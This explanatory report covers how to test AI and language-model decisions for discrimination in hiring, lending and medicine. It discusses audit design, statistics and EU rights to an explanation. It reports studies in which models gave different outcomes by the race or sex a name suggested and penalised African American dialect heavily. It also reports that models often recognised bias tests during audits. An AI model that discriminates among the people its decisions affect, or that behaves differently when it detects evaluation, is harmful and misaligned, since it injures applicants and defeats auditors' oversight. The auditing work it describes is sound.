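Alvarez and Ruggieri (2024), in *Mutatis Mutandis*, use the legal idea of a comparator to explain the difference between the designs. Clara, a researcher and a mother, has published 12 papers, and her university refuses her a permanent post. Mike, who has also published 12, is refused too, while Vincent, who has published 18, gets the post. If the university looks only at publications, Clara's discrimination claim fails when she is compared with Mike. But if motherhood reduced her output by about six papers, Vincent may be the better comparison. Mike is an identical comparator, who differs from Clara only in sex. Vincent is an adjusted comparator, who has the record that Clara might have had as a man. Alvarez and Ruggieri want examiners to be able to choose between the two.

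Existing law on disparate treatment and direct discrimination appears to use a comparator who is identical except for the protected attribute, which Alvarez and Ruggieri call the standard comparator. In *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, quoted in Phenomenal World (2019), a US appeals court asked whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee's race had been different and "everything else had been the same". *Bostock* has the same structure, as does the German flat-viewing case, in which the woman gave the same income and household size under each name.

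The lawsuit that ended race-conscious admissions at Harvard also relied on such a comparison. The challengers' expert considered an Asian American male applicant whose characteristics gave him a 25% chance of admission. The expert estimated that, with everything else unchanged, the applicant's chance would have been more than 36% if Harvard had treated him as white and more than 95% if it had treated him as African American. Before the Supreme Court ruled, Kohler-Hausmann replied that such figures don't show whether the difference is wrongful.

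Alvarez and Ruggieri designed their method for a different claim, indirect discrimination under EU law. The adjusted comparator suits that claim better, because the complaint is that a neutral requirement builds on an existing disadvantage. But the law already provides a simpler route. A woman who fails because she has eight years' experience can show that the ten-year requirement excludes many more women than men, and the employer must then justify it. She doesn't need to prove how much experience she would have had as a man. An adjusted comparator could still help show how the requirement affected her personally, though the employer could answer, as Alvarez and Ruggieri acknowledge, that the job really requires ten years.

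### Records that describe nobody

Changing one field can produce a record that no real applicant would submit. Derek Mobley's CV lists Morehouse, a college for men. If an examiner changed only his recorded sex, the CV would describe a woman with a degree from a men's college. The model would still return a score, and that score would accurately show how it responds to this record. But the model has probably seen few or no such records in training, so the score may be weak evidence of how it treats real women.

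Changing only one field can mislead when another field always matches it. Suppose that in a lender's training data every man has the title "Mr" and every woman has the title "Ms", and that women's scores are 15 points lower. The data can't show which field the deduction belongs to, so one model might attach it to sex and another to the title. Both models would give every real applicant the same score. But if an examiner changed only the sex field, the first model's score would change by 15 points and the second's would stay the same.

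An examiner can avoid this by changing the title together with the sex field. That needs no theory about how sex affects people's lives, because both fields record the same fact. Changing the college is harder to defend. Mobley attended Morehouse partly because of his sex, but also because of his race, his ambitions and his school record, and the examiner would have to choose a replacement. Changing years of experience requires a full causal model. The examiner could also leave out applicants whose edited records look implausible, but this would tend to remove the people whose lives would have differed most had they been the other sex, and the model may treat those people worst.

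Images make the problem worse because they have no field for race or sex that an examiner could change. In 2017, Doshi-Velez and colleagues gave the example of a security system that recognises faces. They wrote that showing it does not discriminate would require another face "similar in every way except for gender", but they did not say how to make one. An examiner could remove a beard, lengthen the hair or narrow the jaw, and each choice gives a different test. Software trained on photographs to edit faces may also add features that tend to differ between pictures of men and women, such as make-up or a smile. If the system then rejects the face, the examiner can't tell which change was responsible.

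The examiner can add the make-up or the smile without changing the apparent gender, to see whether that alone causes a rejection. The examiner can also repeat the test with many faces and several editing methods. Someone must still judge whether each edited face passes as a woman's and otherwise looks the same. In *Johnson*, another government expert had two observers sit in parked cars and decide which drivers looked Hispanic. The judge excluded the expert because the observers had no stated standard. An expert who relies on edited faces should expect a similar challenge.

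An examiner can often test a security system more easily, without editing any inputs. She knows which people the system should admit, so she can compare how often it wrongly rejects real men and real women. This is rarely possible for lending and hiring systems, because nobody knows whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan or done the job well.

### Defending the causal model in court

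The designs place different demands on the expert who presents the results.

| Design | What the examiner changes | What the expert must defend |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation test | The recorded attribute, or a signal of it | The edit changed nothing else that matters, and holding the other inputs fixed is fair |
| Counterfactual fairness | The attribute and the traits it affects | Which traits it affects, by how much, and that the model omits no important cause |
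| Counterfactual situation testing | The same, followed by a search for similar people | All of the above, plus the measure of similarity and the size of the groups |

The party that relies on a causal model, usually the claimant, would have to defend it. In the example of the woman with eight years' experience, her expert says that being a woman left her with three years' less experience. The employer's expert might say one year, in which case her male counterpart would have nine years, score 588 and fail. She wins the comparison only if the true figure is at least two, and nothing in the employer's software could show which figure is right. The experts would have to argue from studies of the labour market, whose averages may not hold for her if, for example, she has no children.

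Alvarez and Ruggieri admit that there is no known true model to check against. They also warn that it is hard to test the common assumption that a model omits no hidden cause. They propose that the people concerned agree on a model in advance. That could work for a company auditing its own system, or for a regulator that publishes a model for a whole industry. But opponents in a lawsuit have little reason to agree, especially when a year's difference in one coefficient decides the case.

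Employers may need such a model too. An employer that adds 36 points to women's scores assumes that being a woman reduces a person's experience by three years, and if a rejected man sues, the employer will have to explain where that figure came from. Even a convincing explanation may not make the bonus lawful under Title VII, because the court will probably compare him with a woman who has the same experience.

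## What have such tests found in language models, and how reliable are they?

A language model that reads CVs usually has no separate field for race, so most examiners change the applicant's name. Economists developed this method, the correspondence audit, to test human employers by sending them matched applications that differ only in a signal of group membership.

In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent nearly 5,000 invented CVs in response to more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They gave half the CVs white-sounding names, such as Emily Walsh, and the other half black-sounding names, such as Lakisha Washington. CVs with white-sounding names received one callback for about every ten sent, compared with one for about every 15 with black-sounding names. A white-sounding name increased callbacks by as much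 as eight more years of experience did.

Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 large companies. The companies replied to 24% of them, and black-sounding names lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points. The most discriminatory fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half of the replies that black applicants lost. Men and women received replies at about the same rate on average, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

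A name is an imperfect signal of race. Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledge that, strictly speaking, they measured the effect of the race a name suggests. They picked names that were much more common among babies of one race in Massachusetts birth records, then asked people in Chicago what race each name suggested and dropped the names that people misread. Because a name can also suggest social class, they compared callbacks with the education of the mothers who chose each name, and found little connection. These checks show how people interpret names, but a language model may associate the same names with race or class differently.

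### Fourteen models, 24,024 pairs each

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a similar experiment on 14 language models. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level US jobs and wrote four pairs of candidates for each. The two candidates in a pair differed only in their first and last names. They told each model to act as a hiring manager and say yes or no to a phone interview for each candidate.

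The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favoured white-coded names by 2.12 percentage points. It accepted 91% of all candidates, so it rejected roughly 10% of those with black-coded names and 8% of those with white-coded names. Gao and colleagues conclude that the model discriminated more than human employers, whose gap they put at 1.6 points. But Kline and colleagues' main figure for employers is 2.1 points, about the same as the model's gap.

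Of the 13 later models, four showed no clear gap between white-coded and black-coded names, and nine favoured black-coded names by between 0.37 and 3.01 points. Two of those nine results could easily be chance in a study that runs 14 tests. Since *Ames*, a rejected white applicant could use such a gap as evidence too. The results for sex were similar, but a model could do well on one attribute and badly on the other. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku showed no clear racial gap but favoured women by 5.80 points, the largest gap in the study.

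Gao and colleagues suggest that developers overcorrected for bias against minorities when training later models, then brought newer ones closer to neutral. That is plausible, but their study included only one model from before 2024 and did not compare training methods.

### What the net gap hides

The gap of 2.12 points is smaller than the share of pairs in which the decision differed, because flips in opposite directions cancel out. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted only the white-coded candidate in 953 of the 24,024 pairs and only the black-coded candidate in 443. The decision therefore differed in 1,396 pairs (5.8%), while the net difference was 510 pairs (2.12%).

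McNemar's test checks whether such an imbalance could be chance. It ignores the pairs in which both candidates got the same decision. If the racial signal made no difference, each remaining pair would be equally likely to favour either candidate, like a coin toss. With b pairs favouring one group and c favouring the other, the test statistic is

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

For GPT-3.5-turbo, this is 509²/1,396, or about 186. Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only one time in 20, so it is very unlikely to explain this result. The table shows the same calculation for three other models in the study.

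| Model | Only white-coded name accepted | Only black-coded name accepted | Pairs that differ | Net gap in points | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 953 | 443 | 1,396 | 2.12, favours white | 186 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,460 | 2,183 | 3,643 | 3.01, favours black | 143 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 193 | 354 | 547 | 0.67, favours black | 47 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 1,382 | 1,421 | 2,803 | 0.16, favours black | 0.5 |

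Changing the name altered twice as many of GPT-oss-120b's decisions as GPT-3.5-turbo's, but GPT-oss-120b would still pass an audit that measured only the net gap.

Bellibatlu and colleagues note that McNemar's test needs only one run of each application, but warn that it misses real effects that cancel each other out. A model that favoured men for warehouse jobs and women for care jobs could pass the test, much as the average for all 108 companies hid the fact that some favoured men and others favoured women.

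### What a single pair proves

Suppose a rejected applicant called Lakisha Washington shows that the model accepts her CV under the name Emily Walsh. The two names differ in more than the race they suggest. One may be more common in the model's training data, or have a surname that the model associates with a profession. The model might also have rejected the CV under another white-coded name, or given a different answer to the same CV and name on a second run.

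An examiner can separate these explanations with a control that swaps one white-coded name for another, and one black-coded name for another, and counts how often the decision changes. Gao and colleagues did not run this control, and their figures show why it matters. Suppose race only ever counts against black-coded names, and everything else about a name is equally likely to help either candidate. Then other causes explain all 443 flips in favour of black-coded names and about 443 of the 953 flips against them. The remaining 510, or 54% of the 953, would be due to race, which barely meets the "more likely than not" standard. For Llama-3.1-8B, where the white candidate would be the one to sue, the same calculation gives 33%.

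The true shares could be much higher. If swapping names within the same racial group almost never changed the decision, race would explain nearly all the flips in both directions. Running those within-group swaps as a control would show whether this is the case.

A single name can make a model look biased. In part of their audit of pain treatment, Young and Matthews gave each group of patients two names. One model, Google's Gemma 3, seemed to rate the pain of every other group slightly higher than that of white men. Nearly all of this difference came from one white man's name, Greg Baker. On a ten-point scale, the model rated the other groups' pain 0.133 points higher than Greg Baker's, but only 0.010 points higher than that of the other white man, Todd Walsh. Young and Matthews did not formally test the difference between the two names, but an audit that used only Greg Baker would have suggested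 a bias against white men.

Removing the name is no substitute for this control, because an employer that compares a named application with an anonymous one may be measuring the effect of having any name at all. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared CVs with and without names. One model rated an underqualified candidate lower when the CV had a name, whether it was a black, Hispanic or white name. Another model rated two stronger CVs higher with all three kinds of name.

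Another method is to shuffle the group labels many times and see how large a gap appears by chance. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) used 1,000 such shuffles to study language models' summaries of CVs. The average sentence length differed between groups by less than one token (a word or part of a word). The differences were statistically significant only because the sample was so large, and they were too small to matter. A court should ask for the size of an effect as well as its statistical significance.

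### Changing the question

An examiner must also choose what to ask the model. Martin Lukk reported in 2026 that language models deciding on charitable aid favoured minority applicants when scoring requests one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. If that were generally true, either party to a lawsuit could get the result it wanted by choosing the format.

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) checked whether the same reversal occurs in hiring, lending and emergency medicine. They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. For each field, they paired each of 12 applications with 40 names, five for each combination of four racial groups and two sexes. The models scored applications from 1 to 5, accepted or rejected them, or ranked them four at a time.

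Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons in advance, covering three fields, three formats and four groups (black, Hispanic and Asian applicants compared with white ones, and women compared with men). About two of 36 would look significant by chance, so they corrected for the number of tests, and none remained significant. They did not find the reversal either. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap between black- and white-coded names was 0.2 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. Black-coded names scored 0.047 points higher when models rated job applicants on the five-point scale. This is about half the advantage Lukk found, and Vohra and Ravikiran do not rule out that it is real.

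### Could the test have found anything?

A finding of no difference means little if the test could not have detected one. Vohra and Ravikiran checked whether their analysis could detect differences by planting gaps of known size in the rankings of emergency patients and seeing whether the analysis recovered them.

| Planted gap | Recovered gap | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
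| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The analysis reliably found the two larger gaps but could not distinguish the two smaller ones from zero. The largest ranking penalty Lukk had reported was only 0.067 positions, for Asian applicants. For hiring, Vohra and Ravikiran therefore collected 12,000 more placements and ruled out a penalty for black-coded names of more than 0.052 positions. They disclose that they decided to do this after seeing their first results. In lending and emergency medicine, the smallest ranking effects they could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 positions, so they could have missed a penalty as large as the one Lukk reported.

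The study is also limited because it used only 12 applications per field, signalled race only by name, and switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning in most runs. When Vohra and Ravikiran switched reasoning on for two models, the small scoring advantage for black-coded names in hiring nearly disappeared. They also let models rank candidates as equal, which earlier side-by-side audits had not allowed. Forcing models to choose between identical applications may explain part of the reversal that Lukk found.

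In a side experiment with reworded scoring instructions, the researchers' schedule accidentally paired black-coded names with weaker applications. Those names appeared to lose 0.32 points, but the difference fell to 0.01 when the researchers compared the groups on the same applications. An opposing expert should check for this mistake early, because it reintroduces the differences in application quality that matching is supposed to prevent.

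### List position and test recognition

The order in which candidates were listed affected their rankings about as much as their demographic group did. Being listed first raised a candidate by 0.11 rank positions on average, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic effect in the same rankings was 0.049 standard deviations, but the margin of error is too wide to say which effect is larger. Rotating the order keeps the advantage of being listed first from distorting the test. If an examiner always lists the black-coded name first, that advantage could hide a small bias against the name or be mistaken for racial favouritism.

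Models also often recognise that they are being tested. When Vohra and Ravikiran presented one application under four names of different races, the models ranked all four as equal every time. This isn't evidence specifically of racial fairness, because the models did the same when the four copies differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. Asked afterwards what the request was for, they described 89% of the racial comparisons as tests of fairness or bias, and the same share of those about hobbies and neighbourhoods. Otherwise identical applications and recognition of a test always occurred together, so the study can't show which produced the ties.

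Vohra and Ravikiran therefore also disguised the test. They ranked four applications of different quality and rotated the names so that each race appeared equally often at every quality level and in every position. The models described only 2% of these requests as bias tests. But the rate depended heavily on how the researchers asked. When given a multiple-choice question that listed "a test of fairness or demographic bias" among the answers, the models chose it for 70% of the disguised requests and 74% of the placebo requests, in which every name came from the same racial group.

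A placebo of this kind also shows how often the whole procedure raises a false alarm. The examiner divides names from one group, such as white men, into pretend groups and analyses them in the usual way. If the analysis finds "discrimination" between the pretend groups, the court should not trust its results for real groups.

### The pain-management audit

Young and Matthews covered more models and settings in their November 2026 audit. They collected 58,080 responses from 17 models in 24 configurations, such as with reasoning switched on or off. Each model assessed the same cases for eight kinds of patient, one for each combination of four races and two sexes. Some prompts stated the patient's race and sex, and others signalled race only by a name. The researchers used six cases of their own and 50 that a clinician had written for an earlier study.

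None of the 1,386 comparisons with a white male patient remained significant after correction for multiple testing across the whole study. Six remained significant under a less strict correction applied separately to each configuration, and all six favoured black patients. In one of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash offered opioids to black men ten percentage points more often than to white men.

The audit rules out large differences in pain scores much more firmly than in treatment. On the clinician's cases, it put all but one of the 238 differences in pain score within a quarter point of zero. But for the decision to offer an opioid, it could rule out only differences larger than about 16 percentage points. A hospital could fairly cite the study to show that these models rated patients' pain alike, but not to show that they would have given every patient the same treatment.

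The study's pilot showed why a biased model might pass. The first version of the cases included the patient's own pain rating, and two of the four models repeated it every time. Their scores could not reveal bias because the models were not assessing the pain.

The model's configuration often affected its recommendations more than differences between patients did. Switching on reasoning made DeepSeek's model offer opioids 9 to 13 percentage points less often. A copy of Gemma 3 running on an outside company's servers recommended the higher dose about 24 points more often than a compressed copy on the researchers' own machine. The two set-ups differed in several ways, so the compression may not be the cause.

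### Names, dialects and labels

A system can treat names fairly and still react strongly to other signals of race. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models with both names and dialect. In one experiment, he inserted names into 211 short biographies. In the other, he wrote 15 self-introductions with the same content in standard American English and in African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. Among many other questions, he asked the models whether they would hire the person.

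The models answered yes 3.1 percentage points more often for black-coded names than for white-coded ones. They answered yes 30.5 points less often for the dialect than for standard English. All 19 models showed both patterns. Törnberg suggests that developers may have corrected the bias that auditors can most easily see, and warns that an audit of names alone could make such a system look unbiased.

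The dialect result is harder to use in court because changing the dialect rewrites the application, and an employer can reply that its model penalises informal writing by anyone. Not all black Americans use the dialect, and some people who use it are not black. If white applicants who write the same way are penalised as heavily, the case is closer to disparate impact, like the postcode deduction. The examiner could add informal writing without the dialect's features as a control, but would have to show that the two versions were equally informal.

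Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, compared four signals of race: a name, dialect, earlier conversations and an explicit statement. They sent 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice to three models. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least two signals gave clear results in opposite directions. An audit that used only one signal would have disagreed with the majority of signals about a third of the time.

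They also asked the models to guess the user's race. GPT-5.2 correctly identified black users 99% of the time when the prompt stated their race, but only 9% to 36% of the time from a name alone, depending on the list of names. A test that finds no effect of names may therefore mean that the model did not connect the names with race. But a model's guess is an imperfect check of this. Another model, OLMo-2, never guessed from dialect that a user was black, yet its answers changed more with dialect than those of the other two models.

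Stating the attribute outright is clearer but can mislead. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which models associated African American dialect with negative stereotypes, but gave much more favourable answers when a prompt mentioned race openly. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found the opposite pattern for German, where labelling someone a dialect speaker increased the bias more than writing in dialect did. An examiner can't assume that a label will produce either a larger or a smaller effect, so it is safest to test the signals that the real application contained.

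### Preparing a test for court

Kline and colleagues think an audit alone may not win a disparate treatment case under Title VII, but could help a claimant build one or help a regulator decide whom to investigate. They say an employer could likewise cite equal treatment in its defence, but would probably need further evidence.

To be useful as evidence, the test has to use the disputed system's own prompt and model version. Gao and colleagues and Vohra and Ravikiran tested general-purpose models with their own prompts, so the plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday* could not use those results to show how Workday's software treated them. The wording of the job advertisement can also affect the result. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, found that six small models recommended women less strongly for jobs whose advertisements used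 words such as "competitive" and "decisive".

The examiner should also test every kind of decision the system makes. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) found that older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were 14% more likely to hire women than men with the same CV, but most of them suggested lower pay for women. If the software both scores applicants one at a time and ranks them, the examiner needs to test both formats, because a system that passes in one may fail in the other.

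Under *Daubert*, a US judge may ask about the test's error rates. The placebo shows how often the test finds bias where there is none, and the planted effect shows how often it misses bias of a known size. Planting a gap in the recorded results checks only the statistics. To check that the model responds to the names at all, the examiner can also instruct a copy of the system to favour one group and see whether the test detects the bias.

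A reliable test also needs enough pairs. If decisions differ within about 6% of pairs, as with GPT-3.5-turbo, an examiner needs roughly 4,700 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a net gap of one percentage point. That would be a large experiment on human employers, but testing software on that scale is cheap. Young and Matthews paid $14.68 for all the responses they bought from commercial providers.

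An examiner can also test an individual claimant's application by running it under many names. Suppose the system rejects it under 10 of 50 white-coded names and 30 of 50 black-coded ones. The second rate is more than double the first, so if a black-coded name never helps, race is the more likely explanation for the claimant's rejection.

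## Would a European court accept the test as an explanation?

A European court would probably accept the result of a perturbation test as part of an explanation, but rarely as the full explanation. EU data protection law entitles people to an explanation of certain automated decisions, whether or not they suspect discrimination. The leading ruling is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), in which the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) interpreted the GDPR's phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved".

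### A phone contract for €10 a month

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a contract costing €10 a month to a customer whom the court calls CK. It relied on an automated credit assessment by the scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B). CK complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered D&B to explain the logic of the assessment. D&B went to court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her any more.

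D&B lost in October 2019. It had told CK only that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and the Federal Administrative Court held that this did not let her understand how it had predicted her behaviour. But when CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce the judgment, the city replied that D&B had done enough, although the company had told her nothing new. She sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert to work out what D&B still owed her. The expert listed four things:

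- the personal data behind each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the formula that produced the score
- the value D&B gave her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data earn the same value, such as age bands

The expert also wanted a list of the scores that D&B had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the answer. The Vienna court had reason to be suspicious, because the score that D&B showed CK indicated very good credit, yet the actual assessment had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

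Anyone with the items on the expert's list could have changed CK's sex and recalculated her score by hand, as in the Finnish credit case. But CK alleged a breach of data protection law, not discrimination, so the courts did not have to decide whether she was denied the contract because of her sex.

### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects. A company may make them if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can give her own view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene. Article 15 entitles her to information about the logic behind the decision.

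A scoring company can owe these duties even when its customers make the final decisions. The case note *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)* describes how a German court asked whether Article 22 covers an agency that passes a probability score to someone else. In this case, known as *SCHUFA* after the credit agency involved, the CJEU answered in December 2023 that it does, if the recipient draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to enter into, perform or end a contract. If Article 22 did not cover the agency, the agency would owe the applicant nothing, even though it knows how it calculated the score and the lender does not.

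### From the formula to the "variation"

In D&B's case, the CJEU began with the word "meaningful". In some language versions of the GDPR, the corresponding word is closer to "useful" or "relevant", and in others it is closer to "important". The English and German words can also mean "intelligible". The court treated these meanings as complementary. It then reasoned that the right is meant to let people contest a decision, which they cannot do effectively without understanding the reasons for it. It concluded that the GDPR grants "a genuine right to an explanation", a broader right than Wachter and colleagues had found in it in 2017.

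Paragraph 58 of the judgment defines this as a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach a particular result. Under paragraph 59, sending a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The formula on the expert's list would therefore not have been enough by itself. Paragraph 61 adds that the person must be able to understand which of her data the company used, and that a system's complexity does not excuse the company from explaining it.

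Paragraph 62 of the judgment describes an explanation that resembles a perturbation test. The CJEU wrote that, for a credit profile like CK's, the Vienna court "could, inter alia" find it sufficient to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. It said in its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), that such information "could in particular be appropriate". This is close to the counterfactuals proposed by Wachter and colleagues, who had argued that such explanations would meet and exceed the GDPR's requirements.

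Both wordings are permissive. A national court may accept this kind of explanation or require another, so a company that provides one can't be sure it has done enough. Paragraph 62 also concerns all the personal data the system took into account, not protected attributes in particular. If a system never receives an applicant's ethnicity, a test that changes only her ethnicity doesn't vary any data the system used, so the unchanged result doesn't explain how the system scored her.

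Suppose an applicant needs 600 points but scores 560, having lost 30 for his address, 15 for his age and 15 for being a man. If the company changes only his sex, he scores 575 and is still refused. A letter reporting only this result would be accurate, but he could easily conclude that his sex didn't count against him, and he would learn nothing about his address, which lowered his score the most. A letter that listed all three deductions and added that a different address and age would together have raised his score to 605 would come much closer to what paragraphs 58 to 62 require.

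A changed result explains more about a decision than an unchanged one. An applicant who learns that she would have been approved as a man knows one decisive reason for the refusal and has something to contest. But she still doesn't know which other data the company used, so the changed result alone would probably not satisfy paragraph 61.

A good explanation does not make a decision lawful either. A lender that writes "we deducted 15 points because you are a man, and you would otherwise have been approved" has given a clear reason, but it has also admitted direct discrimination.

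Article 22(4) of the GDPR bars companies from basing a solely automated decision on special categories of data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless the person has explicitly consented or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. If a system receives applicants' ethnicity and a decision flips when only that changes, the result is also evidence of a GDPR breach. Sex and age are not special categories, so an applicant has to use discrimination law to challenge a decision that flips when either changes.

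### Contradictory scores and alleged secrets

The CJEU also addressed the contradiction between CK's good score and the phone operator's decision to refuse her. If D&B had created a different profile for the operator, CK was entitled to see it. Under paragraph 65, D&B also had to explain how it had produced that profile and why the result differed from the one it had shown her. An examiner who reran only the "equal weighting" calculation would have tested a score that may have played no part in the refusal.

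Austrian law generally denied people access to information if disclosure would endanger a company's trade secret. The CJEU held in paragraph 75 that EU law does not allow such a blanket rule, because it requires the interests to be weighed in each case. Under paragraphs 74 and 76, a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. The same procedure applies to other people's scores, such as those the expert wanted CK to have for comparison.

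This supports part of the Harvard group's 2017 argument. The court quoted official guidance that a company need not disclose its full algorithm, which means the company can keep much of its system hidden from the applicant. But the company can't decide for itself what to keep secret, and it can't use a perturbation test to avoid giving disputed information to the authority. An authority that receives the formula could also run the test itself.

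### How Austria has applied the ruling

The CJEU interprets EU law but leaves the dispute to the national court, so the case went back to Vienna for the court there to decide what D&B must give CK.

Within two weeks of the ruling, Austria's data protection authority issued a circular for credit agencies (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). It wrote that the ruling sets a high standard, that a general description of the scoring method will probably not be enough, and that the answer must deal with the individual's own case. It said an agency "could" provide the information described in paragraph 62, which preserves the CJEU's permissive wording. It also warned that it can fine agencies that fail to answer or to cooperate. According to the blog datenschutz notizen, the Austrian trade-secret rule had not been repealed, but courts and authorities may no longer apply it.

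The Federal Administrative Court applied the ruling on 28 May 2025 in a separate case against a credit agency, as PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* reports. The agency had answered a man's request in 2018 with three pages and denied making any automated decisions. The court followed the rule from *SCHUFA* and held that calculating a score is an automated decision when other companies rely on it substantially. The agency had also claimed that it had no scores for the man, but it emerged during the case that it had given other companies his scores in 2016 and 2018.

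The agency also claimed trade secret protection, but despite repeated requests, it neither specified which information was secret nor submitted it to the court. The court gave the agency four weeks to explain the logic of its scoring. The case suggests that a company that relies on secrecy without following the CJEU's procedure is likely to lose. It doesn't show whether a court would accept a perturbation test, because the agency hadn't offered one.

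### When secrecy counts against an employer

In discrimination law, secrecy can also affect who bears the burden of proof. In *Danfoss* (1989), a Danish union challenged a company that paid everyone in a grade the same basic wage but added individual supplements for flexibility, training and seniority. Employees could not tell how the company had calculated their supplements. The union could show only that men in those grades earned 6.85% more than women on average.

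The CJEU held that if a pay system totally lacks transparency, and a woman shows that women earn less on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate. Otherwise women would have no effective way to enforce equal pay. The union had to show the averages as well as the secrecy. A rejected job applicant would find it much harder to obtain such figures about the employer's other applicants.

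*Meister* (2012) concerned an applicant in that position. Galina Meister, a software developer of Russian origin in her forties, applied twice for the same job at a German company, which rejected her both times without interviewing her or giving a reason. She suspected discrimination based on her sex, age and ethnic origin, and asked to see the file of the person the company had hired. The CJEU held that EU discrimination law gave her no right to that information. But a national court may count an employer's refusal to disclose anything as one of the facts that raise a presumption of discrimination, along with others such as the applicant's suitability for the job. Germany's Federal Labour Court nevertheless rejected her claim in 2013.

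An applicant rejected by software without human involvement is now in a stronger position than Meister was, because she can demand an explanation under the GDPR. An employer that ignores her request breaches data protection law and, following *Meister*, may also give her a fact to use in a discrimination claim.

### Could an employer answer with a test?

Once the burden has shifted, EU directives require the employer to prove that it did not breach the principle of equal treatment. Suppose a rejected woman shows that the employer's software records applicants' sex and that it accepted a man with a similar CV. The employer reruns her application as a man's and gets the same score and rejection. If the record is complete, the model is deterministic and nobody changed its decision, this is strong evidence that the recorded sex was not the reason. The employer would still have to explain why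 the man succeeded, for example by pointing to a qualification she lacked.

The test is much less useful against a claim like the one in *Danfoss*. Suppose managers rate each worker's flexibility, and software pays a monthly supplement of €40 for each point. If women average five points and men six, women receive €40 a month less on average. Changing the recorded sex would not change any supplement, but the employer would not have shown why women get lower ratings or whether the software should use those ratings.

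The CJEU considered this kind of criterion in *Danfoss*. If "flexibility" means the quality of someone's work, and women are systematically rated lower, the employer must have misapplied the criterion, because the court found it inconceivable that women's work is generally worse. If flexibility means availability at different hours and places, women with family duties may be at a disadvantage, and the employer must show that this availability matters for the job. Either way, the court expected the employer to explain how it had applied its criteria, which would force it to make the pay system transparent.

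An employer could therefore use a perturbation test to rebut a suspicion about one recorded attribute, but the test usually wouldn't meet the whole burden of proof. To meet it, the employer would also have to show where the other inputs came from, what people did with the output, and why any criterion that disadvantages one group is justified.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The GDPR right applies when software alone makes a decision or produces a score that largely determines it. The right may not apply if a recruiter reads the software's recommendation and makes up her own mind. Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers more of these cases. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person can ask for an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a listed high-risk system, such as one used for hiring or credit scoring. The decision must have legal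 or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The organisation must then explain the system's role in the decision and the main elements of that decision. A perturbation test of the software does not show how far the recruiter followed the software's output. The test may reveal one main element if changing the protected attribute changes the output, but otherwise it reveals none.

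The European consumer organisation BEUC wants the Commission to interpret Article 86 broadly. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (BEUC, 2026) argues that the CJEU's reasoning about the GDPR also applies to this article, so an explanation should allow people to recognise a breach of their rights, including discrimination, and complain about it. On that view, an employer that had tested its software and found that changing the protected attribute flipped some decisions could hardly leave this out of an explanation. But Article 86 does not mention test results, and BEUC itself is asking for guidelines on what the article requires. An essay published by AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, expects the right to have limited practical effect because it applies only where EU law, notably the GDPR, does not already provide such a right.

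It is also unclear when people can start using Article 86. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 86*, written before the 2026 amendments, gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date, and the European Union did not postpone the article. But it did postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk, until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit. An applicant could argue that her right already exists because the act lists the system's use. The employer could reply that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply.

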